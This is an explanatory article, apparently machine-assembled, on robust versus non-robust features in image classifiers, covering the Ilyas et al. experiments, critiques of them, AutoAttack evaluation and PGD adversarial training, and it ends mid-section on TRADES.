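# Whether neural networks should be steered away from non-robust features, and how

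## What are robust and non-robust features?

In machine learning, a non-robust feature is a pattern in the input that helps a model predict the correct label, but that a very small, deliberate change to the input can reverse. Most research on such patterns concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture's pixel values and output a label such as "dog" or "truck". Reliance on non-robust features is one reason these networks can fail when a picture is changed too faintly for a person to notice. Training can discourage that reliance, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures, so it is not obvious when developers should train a network this way.

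### One altered photograph

The best-known demonstration of the failure is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern to the photograph, and the network labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence (the review *Adversarial Examples*, 2018, gives both figures). The pattern changed each pixel value by no more than about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it.

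The added pattern looks like noise, but the researchers made it by computing whether a small increase or a small decrease in each pixel value would raise the network's error, and moving the value that way. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a simple linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average size m, moving every pixel value by ε in the worst direction shifts the total by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 and weights of size 0.01, the total shifts by about 10.5. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts it by about 0.03, because its effects mostly cancel out.

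Newer and larger models have the same weakness. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. They had full access to the model's internals and changed each pixel value by at most 1.6% of its range, trying to make it report a different object, such as a cat in a photograph of a dog. In 38.2% of 469 image pairs, the model named the false object and also answered that it was present and that the real one was absent.

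The arithmetic of small changes explains how a faint pattern can have a large effect, but not why training would give weight to faint patterns. The definitions below come from an attempt to answer that question.

### The definitions

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks use these patterns because the patterns actually predict the label. Their framework has two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data distribution. For example, a feature could measure how furry an image looks, based on its pixels.

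A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. Formally, it is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E stands for the average over the data distribution. A useful feature is robust if it stays useful when an adversary picks the worst allowed change δ for each input. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ.

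A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second for any γ, even zero. It correlates with the correct label on average, but an attack can reverse that correlation. For tasks with many classes, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes a non-robust feature for one class as one that a small perturbation can turn into evidence for another.

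The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the adversary may make, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the l-infinity norm, the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. An ordinary image file stores every pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and researchers usually divide these by 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each number change by up to 8, so 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. Under the l2 norm, the budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the adversary can change a few values by a large amount if it changes the others little or not at all.

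*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, limits perturbations to 8/255 in l-infinity or 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the limit is 4/255 in l-infinity. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different changes. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. But the l2 budget would let an adversary move a single value halfway across its range.

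### Two features of one photograph

As an invented example, suppose the task is to tell dogs (+1) from cats (−1), and consider two features of one dog photograph. The first is the average brightness of a central region minus the average brightness of its surroundings, so it responds to a large pale shape. The second is the average brightness of every other pixel minus the average brightness of the pixels in between, so it responds to a faint checkerboard texture. An adversary who can change each pixel's brightness by up to 8/255 can brighten one group of pixels and darken the other, changing either difference by up to 16/255, or about 0.063.

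The same change affects the two features very differently because they vary by different amounts across natural photographs. Suppose the shape difference has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the texture difference has a standard deviation of 0.02. Once both features are scaled to variance one, the adversary can move the shape feature by 0.25 standard deviations and the texture feature by 3.14.

| | Shape | Texture |
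|---|---|---|
| Value for this photograph, before | +1.20 | +0.80 |
| Value for this photograph, after the worst perturbation | +0.95 | −2.34 |
| Average of y·f(x) over all photographs, before | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average of y·f(x) over all photographs, after | 0.45 | −2.54 |

Both features are useful, but only the shape is robust. A classifier that adds the two values gets +2.0 for the unaltered photograph and labels it "dog". An adversary who makes the largest allowed change to the texture leaves the shape at +1.2 but lowers the sum to about −1.1, so the classifier labels the photograph "cat".

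This is a special case of a formula that *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) derives for linear features. Usefulness under attack equals ordinary usefulness minus ε times the ratio of the size of the feature's weights to how much the feature naturally varies. A feature is fragile when it varies little from one image to the next compared with how much the adversary can change it. Robustness therefore depends on the adversary's budget. The texture above would count as robust at 1/255 and as non-robust at 2/255, while the shape would remain robust until about 22/255.

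Goh also points out a known flaw in the definition. If a robust, useful feature is mixed with a fragile one that is unrelated to the label, the mixture can satisfy the definition of a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that their experiments on altered datasets rule out such mixtures as the explanation of their results. They also do not claim that non-robust features account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the examples that do not rely on such features "adversarial bugs".

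### What training rewards

A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Standard training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss on unaltered examples:

minimise over θ: E[L(x, y; θ)].

Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst allowed version of each example:

minimise over θ: E[max over allowed δ of L(x+δ, y; θ)].

The standard objective does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, as the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider shows. The classifier adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight w, and the loss is minus the average of y times the total. Apart from a constant term, this equals minus the sum of w·E[y·f(x)] over the features, so each feature affects the loss only through its usefulness. In the example, a unit of weight on the texture lowers the loss by 0.60 and a unit on the shape lowers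 it by 0.70, even though the texture would collapse under a tiny change. Under the adversarial objective, a unit of weight on the texture alone would raise the loss by 2.54.

### Measuring accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy, or standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers can't check every perturbation of a large network's inputs, so they run attacks and count the inputs the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak.

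For years, weak attacks made defences look more robust than they were. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The first two increase the network's loss in repeated small steps while keeping the change to the input within a set limit, and each uses a different loss function. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The fourth uses random search instead of gradients, because some defences only hide the gradients that other attacks need. An input counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds.

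Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case. In 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points, and one CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%. An adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%. Its clean accuracy was 87.1%, so even a sound defence was much less accurate on attacked inputs than on clean ones. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark. The accuracy it measures is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy for the chosen norm and perturbation budget.

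### What "non-robust" does not mean

A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to what the label means, regardless of how large a change it takes to reverse the feature. "Spurious" therefore doesn't mean the same as "non-robust", though writers often use the words interchangeably, as *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) does. Image backgrounds are the standard example of the difference. If most cows in a dataset stand on grass, green pasture predicts "cow" without being part of a cow, and no change of 8/255 per pixel value will turn a pasture into a beach. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarially trained classifiers relied on backgrounds more than standard ones did, which would be very strange if the two words meant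 the same thing.

Conversely, a feature can be fragile but relevant. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small, meaningful parts of an object, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, training that suppresses non-robust features also discards some evidence that a person would call legitimate.

"Non-robust" also doesn't mean "high-frequency", though the two are related. High frequencies in an image are the fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are the gradual variation across the whole picture. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial perturbations against a standard network concentrate in the high frequencies, but that removing those frequencies from the input does not make a network robust. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*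 (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the frequencies involved depend on the dataset and differ markedly between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A non-robust feature can even have the lowest possible frequency. Suppose all the photographs in a dataset had the same average brightness, except that those of dogs were brighter by 2/255. Overall brightness would then predict the dog label perfectly, but a perturbation of 8/255 could reverse it. Black and white stripes one pixel wide have the highest possible frequency, yet the same perturbation would barely change them.

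In the most recent work on frequency, *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The standard network was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 10.0% of them, and the reverse was true for 4.3%. When high frequencies were removed from that 4.3%, the standard network got 31.8% of them right, which suggests that fine detail had been misleading it. Some recovery is to be expected, though, from almost any change to images selected because the network got them wrong. When the researchers transplanted the fine detail of these images into other photographs, the wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases. The effect therefore depends on how the detail lines up with the rest of the picture and not on its frequency alone.

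Finally, a norm is a poor measure of whether a change is imperceptible. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which people can hardly detect but which is large in any of the usual norms. Similarly, shifting the one-pixel stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white. No one would see a difference, but the change is far outside the budget, so a feature that tracks the position of the stripes counts as robust. Conversely, a large grey square six steps darker than a plain grey background is faint but visible on a decent screen. A budget of 8/255 is enough to make the square lighter than the background, so a feature that tracks whether it is darker counts as non-robust.

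"Non-robust" is a narrower term than it sounds. A feature is non-robust if it predicts the label and a specified small change can reverse it, whether or not it is meaningless, finely detailed or invisible. That makes it harder to say what to do about such features. The texture in the dog photograph improves clean accuracy and sharply lowers robust accuracy, and it might be a camera artefact or fur. Should training discourage a network from using it? If so, can the network stop using it without becoming less accurate on ordinary photographs, which are most of what it classifies?

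## Do networks learn non-robust features that are real properties of the data?

The checkerboard texture in the dog photograph was invented, and real networks might fail on faint patterns for a different reason. A network might react to a pattern because of a flaw of its own, such as overfitting to a limited number of training images, and the pattern might not predict the label of any other photograph. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that if such flaws were the whole explanation, fixing them might be enough to make networks robust. But if faint patterns do predict the label, even a network with no flaws would learn them, because standard training rewards anything predictive.

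Ilyas and colleagues tested this by changing which patterns went with which label in the training set, training a new network on the result in the standard way, and measuring its accuracy on ordinary test photographs. If the network does well on these photographs, the patterns it learned must predict the label in them too. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes such as "dog" and "insect".

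### Removing non-robust features from the training set

The researchers first trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5. The layer just before the output turns each image into a list of numbers, and the network classifies the image from those numbers alone. Because adversarial training discourages non-robust features, the numbers should mostly reflect robust ones.

For each training photograph, say of a dog, they then picked a second photograph at random, say of a truck. In 1,000 small steps they changed the truck photograph's pixels until the network produced nearly the same numbers for it as for the dog, and labelled the result "dog". The robust features of the new image should match those of the dog. Anything left from the truck can't help predict the label, because they picked the truck photograph without regard to the label. They call the resulting images a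 "robustified" training set.

As a control, they built a second set the same way, but with numbers from a standard network. The images in this set still look much like the original photographs, so a person would see a truck with the label "dog". The table gives each network's accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.5 |
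|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Editing only the images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%. Training still followed the standard procedure, so that procedure can't be the sole cause of the vulnerability. Engstrom and colleagues use this result to argue against any claim that a component of standard training, such as the architecture or the optimiser, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data.

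Training on the robustified set still produces a far less robust network than adversarial training does. Part of the gap is ordinary failure to generalise. At the smaller budget, this network's robust accuracy was 77% on its own training images, 62% on new images robustified in the same way, and about 48% on ordinary test photographs.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

In the more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the opposite and tried to leave only non-robust features for a network to learn from. They trained a standard network, chose a target class for each training photograph, and perturbed the photograph within an l2 budget of 0.5 so that the network would assign it to that class. They then changed the photograph's label to the target class. An image might show a dog, look unaltered to a person, and carry the label "frog".

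They made two such sets. In the random-target set, they drew each photograph's target class at random. In the fixed-target set, the target was always the next class in the list, so they labelled every dog "frog" and every frog "horse". They then trained a new network on one of these sets and tested it on the ordinary test set, which had the correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
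|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on nine equally common classes. The CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed targets) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the result doesn't depend on quirks of one test set.

The fixed-target score is lower but is the stronger evidence. In the random-target set, what an image visibly shows has almost no connection with its label. A network has little to learn from except the perturbations, so even a weak signal in them could raise its score, including a weak trace of robust features. In the fixed-target set, robust features predict the training label extremely well, but that label is wrong for the test. Every image labelled "frog" shows a dog, so a network that learned from visible shapes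 would call the dogs in the test set frogs and score below 10%. By definition, the perturbations can't reverse a robust feature, so the 43.7% must come from features that a small perturbation can change.

The invented task of telling dogs (+1) from cats (−1) by shape and texture shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker reverses the texture of every training photograph as far as the budget allows, leaves the shapes alone, and swaps the labels. The average product of feature and label is now −0.70 for shape and +2.54 for texture. A linear classifier that uses these averages as its weights gives the original dog photograph a score of −0.70 × 1.20 + 2.54 × 0.80, or about +1.2. It correctly labels the photograph "dog", although every dog in its training set was labeled "cat". With shape alone, the score would be −0.84 and the classifier would label the photograph "cat".

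Ilyas and colleagues also checked which of the two associations their network had learned. On the test set, the network gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label (a dog called "frog") 16.2% of the time. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, a new network trained on the resulting images gave the true label only 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. We would expect this if those perturbations contained few non-robust features, and it makes the main result hard to explain as a general effect of training on wrong labels.

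If non-robust features belong to the data, separately trained networks should learn similar ones. That would explain why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools others. The researchers trained five architectures on the fixed-target set. Those that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

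### The objections of 2019

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, with replies from Engstrom and colleagues. Three of them offered other interpretations of the relabelling experiments.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might contain traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A perturbation of 0.1 can't reverse it but can push it slightly towards the target class, and when the labels are otherwise random, a model can learn from that. To measure the effect, Goh took ten linear features from a robust linear classifier, confirmed mathematically that they were robust, and trained a linear model on them alone. It scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random-target set and 6.8% after training on the fixed-target set.

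So robust features could account for a good part of the random-target result. The 23.5% is a lower bound, since a non-linear model might extract more. Goh compares it with 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet; the full network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10. The 6.8% is below chance, as expected if robust features in the fixed-target set point to the wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues reply that leakage was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-target set, and Goh agrees that this set gives stronger evidence.

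A different objection comes from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features at all. An ordinary attack searches for a perturbation that lowers the attacked network's loss on the target class. Nakkiran added a second term, the average loss of ten other networks on the true class:

minimise over allowed δ: L(f, x+δ, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x+δ, true class).

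The attack searches for a perturbation that fools a network f but leaves ten other networks fᵢ correct. With perturbations limited to 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, it fooled f 98.6% of the time, almost as often as an ordinary attack. But only 0.8% of its examples made a newly trained network give the target class, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of example.

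| Perturbations in the training set | True label on the test set | Shifted label on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, l-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary attack, l2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations learned only from what the images visibly showed. These adversarial examples exploit bugs specific to one network. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but reply that fixing bugs won't be enough as long as other adversarial examples exploit useful features. They also observe that the perturbations the new network learned nothing from were the ones that failed to transfer to other networks, which fits their account of transfer.

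Engstrom and colleagues argue from their own results that networks can prefer non-robust features to robust ones. In Nakkiran's l-infinity run with an ordinary attack, however, the network predicted the shifted label more often than the true one (40.4% to 23.7%), so which association dominates depends on the set-up. The 23.7% is enough to support the claim that useful non-robust features exist, because a network that learned from visible shapes would score far lower.

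Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile when the data contain no fragile pattern. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the images. A simple linear classifier can do this even under perturbations of nearly half the distance from black to white. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a common image network, until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Perturbations of 0.5% of the black-to-white distance then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training before it had memorised the wrong labels. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade found wrong labels in real datasets, including CIFAR, and identified them as one cause of adversarial vulnerability, though they add that removing them isn't enough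 to make a network robust.

The third objection, from *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), is that this kind of learning doesn't require perturbations. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, then used it to relabel the training photographs and discarded those it labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 unaltered, mislabelled photographs scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of real handwritten digits. Wallace concludes that the mislabelled sets only transfer what the first network had learned to the second, a process called distillation.

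Engstrom and colleagues answer that the first network passes on features, which is their own hypothesis. If the half-trained network has learned that frogs appear on green backgrounds, it will label a horse on grass a frog, and a new network can learn from that error that green suggests "frog". This seems right, but a green background is hardly a non-robust feature. Wallace's experiment therefore shows that learning from mislabelled images doesn't by itself prove that non-robust features are involved. The fixed-target set avoids this problem because it keeps every photograph and assigns the wrong labels by a fixed rule. Neither the selection of photographs nor the labels contain information about what the first network learned, so that information has to be in the perturbations. Nakkiran's examples are also evidence against a pure distillation account. They too have the labels that the first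 network gives them, yet a new network trained on them does not recover what the first one learned.

Another explanation concerns the shape of the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes from one class to another. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir and Melamed, 2021) describes how, during training, the boundary first moves very close to the thin region that natural images occupy, then forms shallow dents so that each training image ends up on the correct side. Every image is then a short step from the boundary, in a direction that leads away from natural images. That would explain why adversarial perturbations are tiny and look like noise. An account of this kind also has to explain why the fixed-target perturbations teach a new network to recognise ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*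 (2025) proposes a different explanation, superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

### Other ways of learning from images

All of these experiments trained networks on labels, and a feature that helps a network predict labels might be of little use for anything else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used Ilyas and colleagues' method to build robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then compared four ways of learning from them. One was ordinary training on labels. The other three start without labels: contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same photograph, masked image modelling fills in missing patches, and a diffusion model removes random noise. The researchers then trained a simple linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method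 reached with the original photographs.

The worst of the four ratios was 0.79 for the robustified images and 0.31 for the non-robust images. The gap was even clearer on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where the ratio for non-robust images was 0.65 for training on labels but only 0.07 for contrastive learning. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

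Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and not "real" features, which goes a bit further than their experiment allows. In a non-robust image, most of the visible content comes from a randomly chosen photograph, and a method that fills in patches or removes noise mainly has to model that content. Only the labels single out the faint pattern. The low ratios show that these methods don't learn the pattern, but a pattern they don't learn can still predict the label. The reverse test suggests that each method has non-robust features of its own. Non-robust features extracted from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning but only 18.7% with training on labels.

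The result weakens one of Ilyas and colleagues' stronger claims, that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. That may be true of a network trained on labels, but robust features remain useful under all four methods, which is a reason to think they capture more of what is in the picture.

### Separating features from bugs

Since both non-robust features and bugs exist, it would help to know how often attacks use each. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposes a way to tell them apart, based on Nakkiran's observation about transfer. The researchers retrain the attacked network four times from different random starting weights and average the new networks' outputs. They measure how far this average moves between the original image and the adversarial one, and divide by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes.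 A score near 1 means the image has effectively changed class for the new networks, so the attack probably altered a feature they all use. A score near 0 means the attack exploited a bug in one network.

Two experiments tested the idea. The first repeated the relabelling experiments. Ordinary adversarial examples gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets, while examples of Nakkiran's kind gave 11.3% and 7.8%. The second applied small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to the adversarial images. Ordinary examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of the examples that didn't transfer went back to the correct label, so bugs are much more fragile than non-robust features.

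The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10, which makes them likely bugs. All budgets are in l-infinity, and a dash means the researchers give no figure.

| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Sharpness-aware | 27.8% | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% | – | – |
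| Standard, robustified images | – | 40.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | – | – |
| Adversarial | – | – | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |

Against a standard network, bugs account for most successful attacks at a budget of 1/255 and almost none at 8/255. Adversarial training shifts this pattern to larger budgets, so nearly all successful attacks involve features only once the budget reaches about 32/255. The researchers found the same trend on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

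The exact shares depend on the cut-off. With a strict cut-off of 0.01, only 23.1% of the successes at 1/255 count as bugs, and the researchers suggest that bugs and features lie on a continuum. The score also can't distinguish a real feature from a flaw that all five copies share, which is possible when they have the same architecture and training data. The relabelling results make this less worrying, because a shared flaw wouldn't teach a new network to classify ordinary photographs.

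### Why robustified images still contain non-robust features

The robustified training set has fared worse than the relabelled sets. Networks trained on it have some real robustness, but not much, and it looks much weaker under stronger attacks and larger budgets. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) reports AutoAttack accuracy below 1% at a budget of 4/255 for two small networks trained on a robustified set. It calls their apparent robustness fake because the networks are so confident that their gradients vanish, which makes simpler attacks fail. Li and colleagues got 12.4% at the same budget with random flips and crops during training, and 4.3% without them. At an l2 budget of 0.5, they measured 18.9% with AutoAttack, fairly close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had found with a weaker attack.

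*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that, at 8/255, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 61.6%, compared with 2.0% for a network with standard training on robustified images. At 3/255, the figures were 83.2% and 42.2%, and standard training on the original photographs gave 3.7%.

In the table, only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 look like bugs, which suggests that the robustified images still contained non-robust features. The researchers also used the network trained on robustified images to build another training set by the same procedure. The new images looked like the random photographs they had started from, much as the images of the non-robust control set do. The network had apparently gone back to learning non-robust features, even though its training images were designed to exclude them.

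A dataset doesn't determine which functions of the image a network will compute. A picture that keeps a large robust pattern also keeps the small parts that make it up, and a network can learn those parts separately. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* calls this entanglement and tests for it. The researchers trained networks on random-target and fixed-target sets, where only non-robust features would help, and then tested them on robustified images, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the random-target network should score at chance and the fixed-target network below chance.

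On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the random-target network scored between 21% and 23% on images made with adversarially trained networks. The fixed-target network scored between 11% and 14%, only just above chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%, the random-target network scored between 24% and 31%, and the fixed-target network between 22% and 24%. The ImageNet results are decent evidence for entanglement. However, the scores could also arise because adversarially trained networks aren't perfectly robust, so robustified images may contain some fragile features that the networks used to make them still rely on.

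### How much of the vulnerability non-robust features explain

For standard networks at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the scores suggest that non-robust features are behind nearly every success of an ordinary attack. But an attacker could still succeed against a network without these features if the bugs remained. The scores describe only the perturbations that an attack finds, and ordinary attacks tend to find features, probably because the predictive patterns in the data influence the network's gradients most. Nakkiran's attack found a bug for 98.6% of images at the same 8/255.

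Removing the bugs and keeping the features is easier to try. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights, rather than its inputs, change slightly in the worst direction. Because it gives some robustness to small attacks with no loss of clean accuracy, earlier researchers had suggested that networks trained this way learn more robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* finds that it mostly removes bugs. At 1/255, the share of likely bugs fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average change an attacker needed to manipulate a feature was about 3/255, the same as after standard training, compared with about 13/255 after adversarial training. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 0.6%, no better than after standard training.

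There is good evidence that non-robust features alone can make an image classifier fail at the perturbation sizes researchers normally use. Adversarial training can't show whether removing those features would remove the vulnerability, because it protects against bugs as well as discouraging non-robust features. No single percentage therefore captures how much of the vulnerability comes from each. The evidence comes mainly from convolutional networks and small photographs, although *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports such features in medical images too.

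Better fitting and cleaner labels may stop the smallest attacks, but they won't make a network robust at 8/255. Editing the training images won't either, because the network can still recover fragile features from images meant to have none. The training procedure itself has to penalize the network for using those features.

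## How does training discourage non-robust features?

Adversarial training is the standard way to penalise a network for relying on non-robust features. It alternates between running an attack that searches for a damaging perturbation of each training image and updating the weights so that the network does better on the perturbed images. The search is approximate because nobody can find the worst allowed perturbation exactly for a large network.

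### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of adversarial training. It starts from a random point within the budget around the original image and repeats one operation:

x ← project(x + α·sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)).

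Each step moves every pixel value by the step size α in the direction that should raise the loss, according to the gradient. The projection then moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

The invented dog photograph shows what this does to the two kinds of feature. Reduced to four pixels in a row, the photograph has brightnesses of 0.658, 0.642, 0.358 and 0.342. The shape feature is the average of the first two pixels minus the average of the last two, or 0.30. The texture feature is the average of the first and third minus the average of the second and fourth, or 0.016. Dividing these by their standard deviations, 0.25 and 0.02, gives the same values as before, +1.20 and +0.80. A classifier that adds the two features in effect multiplies the four brightnesses by 27, −23,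 23 and −27 and adds the results, which gives a score of +2.0, meaning "dog".

Suppose the loss is ln(1 + e^(−y·score)), which is 0.13 for this image. To raise the loss, the attack darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others. The attack starts from the unaltered image, and one step of 2/255 lowers the score by 2/255 × (27 + 23 + 23 + 27), or 0.78. After four steps the score is −1.14 and the loss is 1.42. A fifth step would move each pixel 10/255 from its original value, so the projection reduces the change to 8/255.

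The attack has left the shape at +1.20 and pushed the texture down to −2.34. If both features start with a weight of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, one gradient step on the perturbed image raises the shape's weight to 1.09 and lowers the texture's to 0.82. The same step on the unaltered image would have raised both to about 1.01.

Further updates don't remove the texture entirely. Once its weight falls below 8% of the shape's, the attack does more damage by changing the shape, so it leaves the texture alone and the next update raises the texture's weight again. In this example, adversarial training lowers a fragile feature's weight until attacking another feature does more damage.

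This might not work for a real network, because PGD could easily miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found very similar final losses with no extreme outliers, which suggests but doesn't prove that the search is reliable. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step attack, while standard training of the same architecture gave 95.2% on clean images. In a later test with AutoAttack, an adversarially trained network from the same group was only three points less accurate than originally reported, so PGD had not missed much.

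Network size also matters. When Mădry's group trained very small networks against PGD on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although the same networks learned to classify the digits with standard training.

### What the inner search costs

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Training with K steps therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as standard training, or eight times as much with seven steps. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) describes adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower than standard training.

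A single large step would reduce this to about twice the computation of ordinary training, but it often fails. Within a few passes through the training data, accuracy against PGD can fall to almost zero while accuracy against the one-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) links this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, to the fixed size of the step. One network in the paper did well against one-step perturbations of 6/255 but much worse against smaller ones of 2/255, because it had learned to classify correctly where the training attack usually landed but not between there and the original input. The paper's method varies the step size at random and adjusts its range using gradients that training already computes, which prevented the collapse in the paper's experiments.

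### TRADES

Adversarial training has no direct setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues add one in a variant called TRADES, which they derive by splitting robust error into two parts. An attacker can succeed on an input for one of two reasons. Either the network already misclassifies the unaltered input, or it classifies the input correctly but the decision boundary lies within the budget. No input can fall into both groups, so

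robust error = natural error + boundary error.

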